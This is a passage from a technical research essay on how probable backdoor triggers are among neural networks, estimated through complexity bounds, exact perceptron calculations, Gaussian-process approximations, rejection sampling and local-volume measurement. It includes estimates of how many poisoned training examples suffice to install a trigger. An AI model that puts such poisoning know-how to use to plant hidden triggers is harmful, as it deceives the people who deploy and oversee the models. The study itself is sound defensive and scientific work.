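Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the uneven frequencies by how long a description each function needs. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints its list of outputs. Someone who knows the network's layout and the weight distribution could assign a codeword to each function, with short ones for common functions, so that a function with prior mass P needs about −log₂ P bits. A common function therefore always has a short description. In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, the rule is

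P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. No program can compute K exactly, so they substitute Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many distinct pieces a compression algorithm cuts the list into. All the frequent functions in their samples had low complexity.

This rule sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. Common functions must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare. The rule therefore doesn't turn the earlier 19-bit description of a corner patch into a probability. If the backdoored function's probability is far below its limit, that function is rarer relative to the clean one than the description length implies. If the clean function's probability is further below its own limit, the backdoored function is less rare by comparison than the description length implies.

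The strength of the preference for simple functions also varies between networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by drawing the weights of 100 million ten-layer networks from distributions with standard deviations between 1 and 8. Each unit in these networks applies tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of the digit classifier's ReLU rule, which replaces negative sums with zero. Although the scale of the weights barely affects the preference with ReLU, larger weights weaken it with tanh.

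The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a typical function roughly halves with each bit, so random networks are about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that they make up nearly all of the draws.

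Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of a network that produce the preference for simple functions. They evaluated random two-input networks on a grid of points and measured how finely the output varied. Nearly all ReLU networks produced smooth patterns at any depth or weight scale. Networks with tanh or sine units produced much more intricate patterns as depth or weight scale increased. Adding more units to each layer had no effect. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, lowered the complexity, while multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. They conclude that the bias toward simplicity comes from particular components and is not inherent to neural networks. A value of B measured on a ReLU network may therefore not hold for a tanh network with the same number of weights.

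### An exact example

The perceptron is the linear classifier from the earlier example, here with n switches as its inputs. It "fires", or outputs 1, when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose it has no bias term and its weights come independently from one distribution symmetric around zero, such as a Gaussian. Each weight is then equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size.

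The simplest function to consider is the one that never fires. An input with only switch i on gives a sum equal to the weight w_i, so all n weights must be negative. This condition is also sufficient, because any sum of negative weights is negative, and the input with every switch off gives a sum of zero. The prior mass of this function is therefore 2^-n, or 1/128 for seven switches.

With one exception added, the perceptron fires only when switch i is on alone. The weight w_i must be positive and all the others negative, which has probability 2^-n. The perceptron must also not fire when switch i is on together with any other switch j, so w_i + w_j must not be positive. The weight w_i must therefore be the smallest of the n weights in absolute value. Turning on more switches only lowers the sum, so it adds no new condition. Each weight is equally likely to be the smallest, and absolute values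 are independent of signs, so the prior mass is 2^-n / n, or 1/896 for seven switches.

The function with the exception is one seventh as probable as the function without it, a cost of log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits. The conditional backdoor fraction is slightly different, because its denominator includes both functions. If the clean standard is an output of 0 on all inputs other than the exception, then

r = (1/896) / (1/128 + 1/896) = 1/8,

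and B is exactly 3 bits.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number of inputs on which this perceptron fires is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then chooses their signs. There are 2^n equally likely ways to choose the signs, and each makes the perceptron fire on a different number of inputs. With two weights of sizes 1 and 3, for example, the perceptron fires on no inputs if both are negative, on one if only the smaller is positive, on two if only the larger is positive, and on three if both are positive. For seven switches, the probability of firing on exactly one input is therefore 1/128. This agrees with the total prior mass of the seven single-switch exceptions, which is 7 × 1/896 = 1/128.

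The perceptron cannot make an exception that applies only when two switches, i and j, are both on. If it fires when both are on, then w_i + w_j is positive, so at least one of the two weights is positive, and the perceptron also fires when that switch is on alone. The prior mass of such an exception is therefore zero, and its negative log is infinite.

Each of these exceptions changes the output on one input, whereas a trigger should work on many. A closer analogue of a backdoor is a perceptron that outputs 0 on all 64 inputs with switch i off and 1 on all 64 inputs with it on. The other six weights must be negative, and w_i must exceed the sum of their absolute values, so that the output is 1 even when every switch is on. For weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, Mingard and colleagues calculate a prior mass of 2^-n / n!, which is 1/645,120 for seven switches. The clean standard requires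 only that the other six weights be negative, which has probability 1/64, so r is 1/10,080 and B is 13.3 bits.

| When the perceptron fires | Prior mass with seven switches | Cost relative to never firing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1/128 | 0 bits |
| Switch i on, all others off | 1/896 | 2.8 bits |
| Switch i on, others in any position (uniform weights) | 1/645,120 | 12.3 bits |
| Switches i and j on, all others off | 0 | infinite |

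The figure of 13.3 bits is far below the 64 bits that independent coin flips on the 64 triggered inputs would give, but above the 1.7 to 5.5 bits found earlier for moderate and strong triggers in the linear digit classifier. In that classifier, every clean image had the same margin, but here one weight has to outweigh up to six others. In half of the perceptrons that meet the clean standard, w_i is negative and the trigger has no effect. Nearly all of the other half fire on some but not all triggered inputs.

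B also depends on the weight distribution. With five switches and uniform weights, the same calculation gives r = 1/240, or 7.9 bits. Mingard and colleagues estimate from samples that Gaussian weights make this function roughly three times as probable, which lowers B to about 6.2 bits. The trigger requires one weight much larger than the rest, which a Gaussian occasionally produces. Their theorem about the number of firing inputs holds for both distributions, so it doesn't account for this difference.

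Small changes to the architecture can make an impossible exception possible. If the perceptron adds a random bias to its sum, it can be one that fires only when switches i and j are both on. The bias must be negative enough to cancel either weight alone but not both together. With a very small random bias, a perceptron that fires only when all switches are off is exactly as probable as one that never fires, because the sign of the bias decides between them. Mingard and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units with biases can compute any function of seven switches, so no exception is impossible in such a network.

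Even the coding of the inputs can affect the count. If "off" is −1 instead of 0, flipping all the switches reverses the sign of the sum. A perceptron without a bias then fires on exactly half of the inputs, so it can't represent a function that never fires or one that fires on only one input.

The example also shows that description length can be a poor predictor of a trigger's prior probability. "Fire when switch i is on" is a shorter rule than "fire when switch i is on and all the others are off", yet with uniform weights it is 720 times less probable. Lempel-Ziv complexity also ranks the two rules incorrectly. If switch i is the last switch, the outputs for the shorter rule alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, which gives a complexity of 21, while the longer rule has a complexity of 24.5. For the first switch, the longer rule has a complexity of only 21, although symmetry makes all seven single-switch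 exceptions equally probable. The complexity differs because, unlike prior probability, it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed.

Mingard and colleagues suggest looking instead at the conditions the weights must satisfy to produce a function. They conjecture that functions with more complex conditions are rarer, for instance when an inequality involves more than two weights. This correctly predicts that the trigger rule is rarer than the single exception, because the trigger rule requires one weight to exceed the sum of all the others, while the single exception only requires comparisons between pairs of weights. But nobody has a simple list of such conditions for networks with hidden layers, so counting is still more reliable.

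### How many draws are enough

If a function has prior mass p, N draws produce it about Np times, and the estimate of p has a relative error of about 1/√(Np). An error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, which would take about 90,000 draws for the single-switch exception (p = 1/896) and about 65 million for the trigger rule (p = 1/645,120). The sample of 90,000 would also contain about 700 perceptrons that never fire, so the ratio of that count to the single-switch count would have an error of about 11%, or 0.15 bits.

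A sample with no hits still gives an upper limit on a function's probability p. The chance of missing the function N times in a row is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which falls to 5% when Np is about 3, so p is below 3/N with 95% confidence. After 90,000 draws without a hit, the limit is 1 in 30,000. Zero hits could mean that the function is possible but rare, like the trigger rule, or impossible, like the two-switch exception. A study that finds no backdoors should therefore report this limit rather than a prior probability of zero.

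Only draws that meet the clean standard count toward N when estimating the conditional fraction r. If 1,000 networks meet it and none obeys the trigger, r is below 0.003 and B is at least 8.4 bits. If the 19-bit estimate for the digit classifier is right, measuring r to within 10% would take about 50 million networks that meet the clean standard. Each extra ten bits multiplies that number by about a thousand, so direct counting can't measure B when it is large.

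Sampling can overestimate the probability of the rare functions that happen to appear. Suppose a million different functions each have a prior mass of 10^-12. In 100 million draws, about 100 of them will appear, once each, and each will get an estimated probability of 10^-8, which is 10,000 times too high. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave functions that appear only once out of their plots. The problem arises from selecting functions because they appeared, so it doesn't affect a trigger chosen before the draws, as long as the study also reports the triggers with no hits.

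Depth can also reduce the number of useful draws. Mingard and colleagues prove that adding layers to very wide ReLU networks without biases makes the outputs more lopsided on average. In their experiments, nearly every random network with many layers gave one output for all inputs. Such networks fail any clean standard that requires both outputs, so it may take many more draws to get the same number of usable examples from deep networks as from shallow ones.

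### Estimating probabilities too small to count

For very wide networks, we can calculate probabilities without drawing any networks. The output for an image is the sum of contributions from many hidden units with random weights, and such a sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of units grows. The outputs for several images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network's function approaches a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, and its covariance matrix measures how strongly the outputs for each pair of images vary together. The images, the architecture and the variances of the weights and biases determine the covariances.

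A labelling specifies which outputs must be positive and which must not, so its prior mass is the probability that a draw from this Gaussian has those signs. No simple formula gives that probability for more than a few images, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use expectation propagation, which replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors until they are consistent with one another. This method gives the logarithm of the probability, so a probability as small as 10^-100 takes no more computation than a larger one.

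To apply this to a backdoor, one would take clean sevens and ones, add a stamped copy of each seven, and compute the covariance matrix for all the images. Expectation propagation would then give the prior mass of the correct labels on the clean images alone, and of those labels together with "one" on every stamped seven. r is the second mass divided by the first. Computing the same ratio with "seven" as the label on the stamped images would give the fraction of networks that ignore the patch, using the same matrix.

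With one seven and its stamped copy, the calculation is exact. If the two outputs have correlation ρ, the probability that the stamped copy gets the other label is

r = arccos(ρ) / π.

Suppose the seven's pixel values have a squared length of 100, and the patch turns nine black pixels white, which adds 9. Without hidden layers, ρ is √(100/109) = 0.958, so r is 0.093 and B is 3.4 bits. Mingard and colleagues' formula for one very wide ReLU layer raises ρ to 0.960 and B to 3.5 bits. More ReLU layers raise ρ further, so the network becomes slightly less likely to classify the two images differently.

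As in the earlier linear example, the number of bits needed to flip many sevens depends on whether they flip together, so ten stamped sevens could require anything from 3.5 to about 35 bits. Tanh networks with large weights are in what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In an extreme case, the stamped and clean images would have unrelated outputs, so each flip would require only one bit, but 250 flips would require 250 bits, as in the coin-flip estimate. In a smoother network, each flip is less likely, but the flips are more likely to occur together, so a preference for simple functions could either raise or lower B.

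In their work on SGD and Bayesian sampling, Mingard and colleagues took 100 test images of odd and even digits, flipped a chosen number of the labels at random, and used expectation propagation to compute the probability of each resulting labelling. The log probability fell almost linearly with the number of wrong labels. The probability of several errors together was close to the product of their separate probabilities, as one would expect from unrelated errors. Repeating the calculation with images stamped with a shared patch would show whether the patch changes this relationship, and by how many bits.

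The evidence that the approximation works is encouraging but limited. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million samples from a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and found that the frequencies of its labellings of ten random MNIST images agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process. Expectation propagation was less accurate and appeared to overestimate probabilities. On sets of 1,000 inputs, the logarithms of its estimates differed by up to about 10% from those of a second approximation. If the clean labels alone have a probability of 2^-300, an error of that size is 30 bits, more than the entire 19-bit estimate for the patch. Some of the error should cancel when subtracting two similar calculations, but nobody has tested how much. The ten MNIST images were also unrelated, whereas a backdoor requires opposite labels on pairs of nearly identical images.

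The variances of the weights and biases are another source of uncertainty. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that most of their results held across a range of variances, but one choice of variances reversed their estimate of which of two image collections was harder to learn. This is a further reason to repeat a backdoor calculation with several variances.

Expectation propagation gives the probability of one exact labelling at a time, so a success threshold below 100% requires summing over every labelling that meets it. With 250 stamped sevens and a 90% threshold, about 2^114 labellings qualify, which is far too many to sum. Drawing outputs from the Gaussian process and counting successes avoids the sum, but then the limits on counting apply again.

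The Gaussian process approximation may be least reliable for narrow networks, where direct counting is easiest. In a network with 64 hidden units, several units sometimes respond strongly to the patch by chance, which makes the network much more likely than average to obey the trigger. If obeying the trigger is rare, these unusual networks could account for most of the cases. An infinitely wide network has no such variation because the contributions of its hidden units average out, so the Gaussian process could underestimate how common backdoors are. A small experiment could test this with five sevens and their stamped copies. These ten inputs have only 1,024 possible labellings, so ten million draws at several widths would show where the approximation goes wrong.

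## Using guess and check to estimate the backdoor fraction

Guess and check repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that label every training image correctly. It works on real images, which have too many possible pixel values for anyone to tally every function, and it does not assume that the network is infinitely wide. Researchers have used it to compare random networks with trained ones on tasks with a few dozen training images, but apparently not to look for triggers. On tasks of that size, it could measure backdoor fractions as small as about one in a million (2^-20).

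### Exact samples from the posterior

Let P(S) be the probability that one random draw fits the training set S, and P(f) the prior mass of some function f that fits it. Guess and check returns f at draw t if the first t − 1 draws fail and draw t gives f. Adding up these probabilities for every t gives

P(return f) = Σ (1 − P(S))^(t−1) P(f) = P(f) / P(S).

An accepted network is an exact sample from the prior conditioned on fitting the data, which is the Bayesian posterior from the first section. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe the procedure as rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a conditional distribution. Unlike expectation propagation, it has no approximation error, only the sampling error of a finite count. The acceptance rule can also tolerate some mistakes. For example, a rule of "at least 95% correct"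 gives exact samples from the prior conditioned on meeting that standard.

### Random networks and trained networks

The volume hypothesis came out of an experiment with guess and check. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks found this way were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by SGD, at least with few training examples. The experiment used pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, with 2 to 32 training images. The network was LeNet, an early design that slides small filters across the image, and it had more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A network that large can fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so random fits were not guaranteed to be accurate on test images.

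However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, which they computed after rescaling each layer's weights. In the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they explain that SGD would have done much better without this restriction, because most guess-and-check networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to SGD's poor initial weights. They used each method to find 2,000 LeNets that fit the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With initial weights between −1 and 1, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialization, the usual method, which scales the weights according to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3% while guess and check hardly changed. Large initial weights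 produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once a network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients are then too small for SGD to move the weights any further.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from 500 networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fit the training images, but SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. So the functions that SGD finds on this task occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the data, which is evidence against the volume hypothesis for small training sets. Pakman and colleagues later found that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

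When Peleg and Hein widened LeNet from 269 weights to 43,746, SGD's test accuracy on MNIST improved, but that of guess and check stayed about the same. The probability that guess and check accepted a network also stayed about the same. Adding layers lowered that probability and made the accepted networks less accurate. It also made SGD less accurate on harder pairs of classes. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern in fully connected and residual networks, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10, and it still held with 128 images of zeros and sevens.

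Peleg and Hein found that SGD favors networks with large margins, meaning that an image has to change a lot before the network labels it differently. This matters for backdoors because, in the linear classifier from the second section, r = Φ(−m/a), which falls as the margin m grows. If LeNet behaves similarly, a random trigger will work less often on networks trained on clean images than guess and check suggests. The stable acceptance probability is more convenient, because a narrow network, which takes less compute, can replace a wide one on the clean task. It is unknown whether r is equally stable.

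### How many examples a random network needs

Buzaglo and colleagues explain why random networks that fit the data can generalize at all. A target function with prior mass p takes about 1/p draws to find, so on average guess and check stops by then at the latest. All of those networks could have come from the random-number generator before anyone looked at the data, so the procedure amounts to choosing from a fixed list of about 1/p candidates. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, and N only has to be large enough to eliminate the bad candidates on a list of that length. They prove that an error below ε has probability at least 1 − δ if

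N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The acceptance probability P(S) is at least p, because functions other than the target may also fit.

Clean examples don't protect against backdoors here, because a backdoored network can classify every clean image correctly. But the theorem holds for any prior, so we can restrict the prior to networks that meet the clean standard and treat stamped sevens as the examples, with "one" as their correct label. The probability p then becomes r, the probability of a trigger that works on every stamped seven, and N becomes the number of poisoned examples. For a trigger success rate above 90% with 95% probability, the formula gives about 173 poisoned examples if the backdoor takes 9 bits, 242 if it takes 19 and 1,844 if it takes 250.

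These are upper limits, and they assume that training samples from the posterior. Installing a backdoor that random search would never find could therefore take fewer than two thousand poisoned examples, so successful poisoning attacks don't rule out a very small prior probability of backdoors.

Buzaglo and colleagues also derive lower limits on p by counting the large networks that contain an exact copy of a small target network and ignore their remaining units. In a version of the digit classifier where each weight takes one of four values, including zero, a target with one more hidden unit to detect the patch requires 784 more weights to have exactly the right values, which adds 1,568 bits. This is far above both earlier estimates of B, 19 and 250 bits, because the count leaves out every other way to build the backdoor. For example, most of the 784 weights would not need exact values,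 and existing units could do part of the detection. Such a limit shows only that the target is possible and cannot replace sampling.

A network needs extra bits to fit each wrong label when the wrong labels share no trigger. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) analyzes networks that fit N examples, a fraction e of which have corrupted labels. A network with two-valued weights can fit them using roughly H(e) × N weights, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). At e = 1%, this is about eight one-bit weights per wrong label. Poisoned examples should need fewer bits each if the patch affects all stamped sevens alike, as it does in the linear classifier.

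Whether that happens depends on how strongly the architecture links a network's outputs on different inputs. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* gives an extreme case in which the links disappear. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, using a product of random weight matrices, and the test measurements are orthogonal to the training measurements. As the layers get wider, the entries of the product approach independent Gaussian variables, so fitting some measurements gives no information about the rest. Guess and check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Adding layers strengthens the links, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one (every row is a multiple of a single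 row). If the target also has rank one, the probability of a poor reconstruction falls in proportion to one over the depth.

Stamped sevens are a more favorable case because they share the patch and much of their shape, and wide ReLU networks give correlated outputs on similar images. The contrast with Peleg and Hein, who found that depth made random networks worse, suggests that results about depth may not carry over from one task to another.

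Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that, given enough examples without noise, almost every weight setting that fits them reproduces the target function on all inputs. The number of examples required is at most the number of weights, minus the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the target, plus one. The theorem doesn't rule out backdoors in the digit classifier, because it covers networks with smooth activation functions that match the target's numerical outputs exactly. The digit classifier uses ReLU and only has to get the sign right, so it can still label stamped images differently.

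### Accepting on clean images and counting triggers

The most direct way to estimate r is to use only clean images in the acceptance test. Each accepted network then classifies stamped copies of sevens that were not in the training set. The fraction of accepted networks whose trigger success rate reaches the threshold is an estimate of r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher makes 10 million draws and one in 500 fits the clean images. That gives 20,000 accepted networks. If 40 of them obey the trigger, then

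r = 40 / 20,000 = 0.002, and B = −log₂ 0.002 ≈ 9 bits.

The relative error in the estimated backdoor fraction is about 1/√40, or 16%, which is 0.2 bits. A 95% confidence interval for B runs from about 8.5 to 9.5 bits. The count of 20,000 has an error of less than 1%, so it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in B. The absolute prior mass of backdoored networks is 40 in 10 million, or about 18 bits, with 9 from the clean task and 9 from the trigger.

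This r applies to networks that fit the training images, which may be a weak standard. Peleg and Hein's random networks fit 16 images perfectly but got about 17% of the test images wrong, and few people would call such a network backdoored rather than just inaccurate. The researcher should also measure every accepted network on clean test images and report r separately for the accurate ones. If 2,000 of the 20,000 networks exceed 95% test accuracy and four of those obey the trigger, r is still 0.002, but the relative error is now 50%.

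### Adding poisoned examples one at a time

Poisoned examples can also be part of the acceptance test. The researcher takes the networks that fit the clean images, adds one stamped seven labelled "one", and records the share s₁ that still fits. A second poisoned example gives s₂, the share of the remaining networks that fit it as well, and so on. After k poisoned examples, the product

r_k = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

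is the fraction of the original networks that label all k stamped images "one".

Fitting k poisoned examples is easier than responding to the trigger on new images. In the invented example, suppose that 40 of the 20,000 accepted networks label every stamped seven "one", 2,000 label a random half of them "one", and the other 17,960 label none of them "one". The table shows the expected results.

| Poisoned examples | Networks that still fit | −log₂ r_k | Share of these that obey the trigger |
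|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 bits | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1,040 | 4.3 bits | 4% |
| 2 | 540 | 5.2 bits | 7% |
| 5 | about 102 | 7.6 bits | 39% |
| 10 | about 42 | 8.9 bits | 95% |

After five poisoned examples, most of the remaining networks have fitted them by luck and would fail on half of any new stamped sevens. r_k comes close to r only after about ten examples. Stopping at two would make the backdoor appear to take 5.2 bits instead of 9, so the researcher has to test the remaining networks on stamped images not used in the selection. With a success threshold below 100%, r_k can also fall below r, because a network that responds correctly to the trigger on 90% of images will eventually get a poisoned example wrong.

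The last column is the probability that guess and check, trained on k poisoned examples, returns a backdoored network. Ten poisoned examples are enough for 95% here, while Buzaglo and colleagues' formula guarantees that 173 are enough. The formula gives a higher number because it also has to cover worse cases, such as many networks that obey the trigger on slightly fewer images than the threshold requires.

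The survival rates also help show whether networks treat the stamped sevens as a group. If each poisoned example were an unrelated exception with a survival rate of 10%, five of them would reduce 20,000 networks to an expected 0.2. In the table, the rate starts at 5% and is above 50% from the second example onward. This rise doesn't prove that the patch is responsible, because survival rates rise on average whenever some networks are more inclined than others to answer "one", regardless of the patch. The control with a different random patch on each seven shows how much of the rise comes from these differences between networks.

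Multiplying survival rates does not reduce the number of draws needed, because the networks left at the end are the same ones a direct count would have found among the original 20,000. Multiplying could help estimate the frequency of rarer backdoors only if the researcher could refill the pool after each step with new networks that still fit, and guess and check can produce those only by starting again from random weights.

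### Checking for errors

Random networks often favor one label, and Peleg and Hein point out that this can make them less likely than coin flips to fit a small training set. An accepted network that favors the label "one" may assign it to most stamped sevens because it also assigns it to many unstamped sevens. The trigger success rate should therefore include only sevens that the network classifies correctly without the patch.

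The acceptance rule should depend on labels rather than on loss, because loss varies with the scale of the weights even when no label changes. Loss can be corrected for scale, but the choice of correction can change the result. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a measure of the size of the weights and found that wider random networks did better at a given loss. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the network's sensitivity to changes in its input, the trend reversed.

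The rule for when to stop drawing can also bias the result. Peleg and Hein drew until they had N accepted networks and estimated the acceptance probability as N/M, where M is the number of draws. With N = 100, as in most of their experiments, the estimate is about 1% too high on average. With N = 1, a true probability of 1 in 500 would be estimated about six times too high on average. Using (N − 1)/(M − 1) removes the bias for any N above one. The same correction applies to r if the researcher keeps collecting networks until a chosen number obey the trigger.

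Finding accepted networks takes much more computation than stamping images, so a researcher may want to try many triggers on the same 20,000 networks. This is fine if the study reports the results for all of them. But if 1,000 triggers each have a true r of 0.002 and their counts vary independently, the counts will average 40 and the highest will be around 60. Someone who reports only the most successful trigger will then get 8.4 bits instead of 9. To single out a trigger, the researcher can choose it using half of the networks and estimate its r on the other half.

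### How the cost grows

A function that assigned labels at random would fit n images with probability 1/2^n for two classes and 1/10^n for ten. With two classes, this means about 65,000 draws per accepted network for 16 images and about 4 billion for 32. With ten classes, 16 images would take 10^16 draws. Real networks can need considerably fewer draws because they tend to give similar images the same label, but the number still grows quickly with both the training set and the number of classes. Peleg and Hein used only two classes for this reason. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, guess and check took too many draws with ReLU, which sets many entries to zero, even for 5 by 5 matrices.

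Requiring a backdoor multiplies the expected number of draws by 1/r. In the invented example, one draw in 250,000 gives a network that fits the clean images and responds to the trigger. With the same acceptance rate and r = 2^-19 (19 bits), one draw in 262 million would give such a network, and estimating r with an error of 10% would take about 26 billion draws. This is feasible for a network as small as the digit classifier, especially since the program can discard a network at its first wrong label, usually after only a few images. At 250 bits, finding a single backdoored network would take about 10^78 draws.

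For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that improve a network step by step, for example by changing one weight at a time. They acknowledged that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Such a search does not sample from the prior, so the share of backdoored networks among those it finds would not be an estimate of r.

Another way to reduce the compute needed is to draw the guesses from a different distribution. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of trained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and measured how often this improved their scores on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles. A larger share of the changes helped in larger models. A majority vote among the best of 5,000 guesses matched standard training methods on many tasks. The same procedure could count how many small changes to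 a clean model make it respond to a backdoor trigger. But that count would cover only the region around one trained network, where random initial weights almost never land.

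## Estimating the volume around a trained backdoored network

When backdoored networks are too rare to find by random draws, a researcher can train one and estimate its local volume, which is the prior mass of the region around it where behavior stays close to that network's. Researchers have estimated local volumes for networks with a few thousand to billions of weights, but apparently not to compare a clean network with one that has a planted trigger pattern. The estimates can also be too low by millions of orders of magnitude, while a backdoor may lower the log prior probability by only a few dozen bits.

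### Measuring a region from its center

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, introduced the method to explain why SGD avoids the many networks that fit their training data but fail on new images. It starts from a trained network, called the anchor, whose n weights are a single point in n-dimensional space. The researcher picks a random direction and moves away from the anchor in a straight line until the training loss exceeds a cutoff, which Huang's group set at 0.1. The distance traveled is the radius r in that direction. After repeating this for many directions (they used 3,000), the researcher computes the volume as

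V = ω_n × (average of r^n),

where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. In two dimensions this is the familiar πr², averaged over all directions.

The method counts only the points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the low-loss region. These points form a shape called a star domain. The method misses any part of the region that lies around a bend or behind a ridge of higher loss.

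The exponent n turns small differences in radius into enormous differences in volume. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size that Huang and colleagues give for one of their image classifiers, a radius 9% larger in every direction makes the volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. The radius therefore has to be measured very precisely. For the digit classifier, which has 50,240 weights, the 19-bit estimate of B corresponds to a difference in radius of only 0.026%.

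### Why random directions miss most of the volume

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of radius 1 and half of radius 10. The volume of an ellipsoid is ω_n times the product of its radii, so the true factor is 10^500. In a direction u, the radius satisfies

1/r² = Σ u_i² / R_i²,

where u_i is the component of u along axis i and R_i is the radius of that axis. A typical random direction has about half of its squared length on the short axes and half on the long ones. Then 1/r² = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, so r is about 1.41 and r^1000 is about 10^148. The short axes dominate because a line leaves the ellipsoid once it has gone too far along them, however much room remains along the others.

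The average of r^1000 over all directions is still exactly 10^500. But almost all of that average comes from about one direction in 10^350, which points nearly along the long axes and where r^1000 is around 10^850. In ordinary samples, r^1000 varies by only about ten orders of magnitude around 10^148, so drawing a million directions instead of a thousand would bring the estimate only slightly closer to 10^500.

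Scherlis and Belrose explain that the radius in a typical direction reflects the harmonic mean of the squared radii, which small values dominate, while the volume depends on the geometric mean. Neural networks have far more dimensions, one for each weight, and a far wider range of radii than this ellipsoid. Scherlis and Belrose found that the raw method underestimates the networks' volumes by millions of orders of magnitude.

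### From volume to prior mass

Scherlis and Belrose replaced the training loss with a cost that measures changes in behavior directly, the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the anchor and the altered network, averaged over a set of inputs. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. This cost needs no labels and is zero at the anchor, so it also works for networks that have not finished training. Scherlis and Belrose usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

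Ordinary volume can also be infinite. In the digit images that Scherlis and Belrose used, several pixels are always blank, so the weights on those pixels can take any value without affecting the output. Their solution was to weight each point by its density ρ under the initialization distribution, which turns the volume into prior mass. For an anchor θ and a direction u, the calculation replaces r^n / n with

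∫ ρ(θ + t u) t^(n−1) dt, from t = 0 to t = r.

This stays finite even when r is infinite, because a Gaussian density falls faster than any power of t grows.

To find the long axes, the method uses information that the optimizer already has. Adam, a common variant of SGD, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. If a weight has small gradients, changing it probably has little effect, so the region probably extends far in that direction. The method uses a matrix P to stretch each random direction u toward such weights, which gives v = Pu, and measures the radius along v. It then divides by the length of v to the power n to keep the average over all directions correct. This is a form of importance sampling, which draws influential cases more often and counts each one less.

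In the ellipsoid example, a perfect P would make every sample return exactly 10^500. If the optimizer's data implied that the long axes were only five times as long as the short ones, a typical sample would give about 10^452, which is far better than 10^148 but still 48 orders of magnitude too low.

### Tests on three networks

The smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose tested has 4,810 weights and classifies handwritten digits. They compared several choices of P, including some based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the cost function around the anchor. Using only the diagonal of the Hessian, or Adam's squared gradients, gave much larger estimates than the raw method. To their surprise, the full Hessian barely helped. Even in this small network, the final estimate was almost equal to the largest of the 3,000 samples, so a single sampled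 direction essentially determined the result.

The second network was a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the normally trained network, one outlying direction dominated the raw estimate and came close to the values found with importance sampling. This would be expected if the radii have a long-tailed distribution and the sample happens to include part of the tail.

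For Pythia 31M, they measured behavior on 20 passages of text and used 1,000 directions. This gave the estimate of one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) mentioned earlier, or about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Some of this improbability may be real, since a Gaussian prior gives very little probability to weights that training has made much larger than usual, but the estimator may also have underestimated the volume.

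The figure also depends heavily on the cutoff. In both larger networks, the estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would if the cost function were quadratic. For Pythia, a cutoff ten times higher would therefore raise the estimate by about 15 million orders of magnitude. With a cutoff of one millionth of a nat, the estimate for one ConvNeXt network collapsed because rounding errors kept the search for the radius from converging.

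### Lower bounds and their differences

These estimates are very unlikely to be much too high. The volume estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume of the star domain, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds the true value by a factor of k is at most 1/k. An overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude has probability at most 10^-100, and even that error would be tiny compared with 360 million orders of magnitude. The largest of several estimates is therefore probably the most accurate, and Scherlis and Belrose used this to choose between versions of P.

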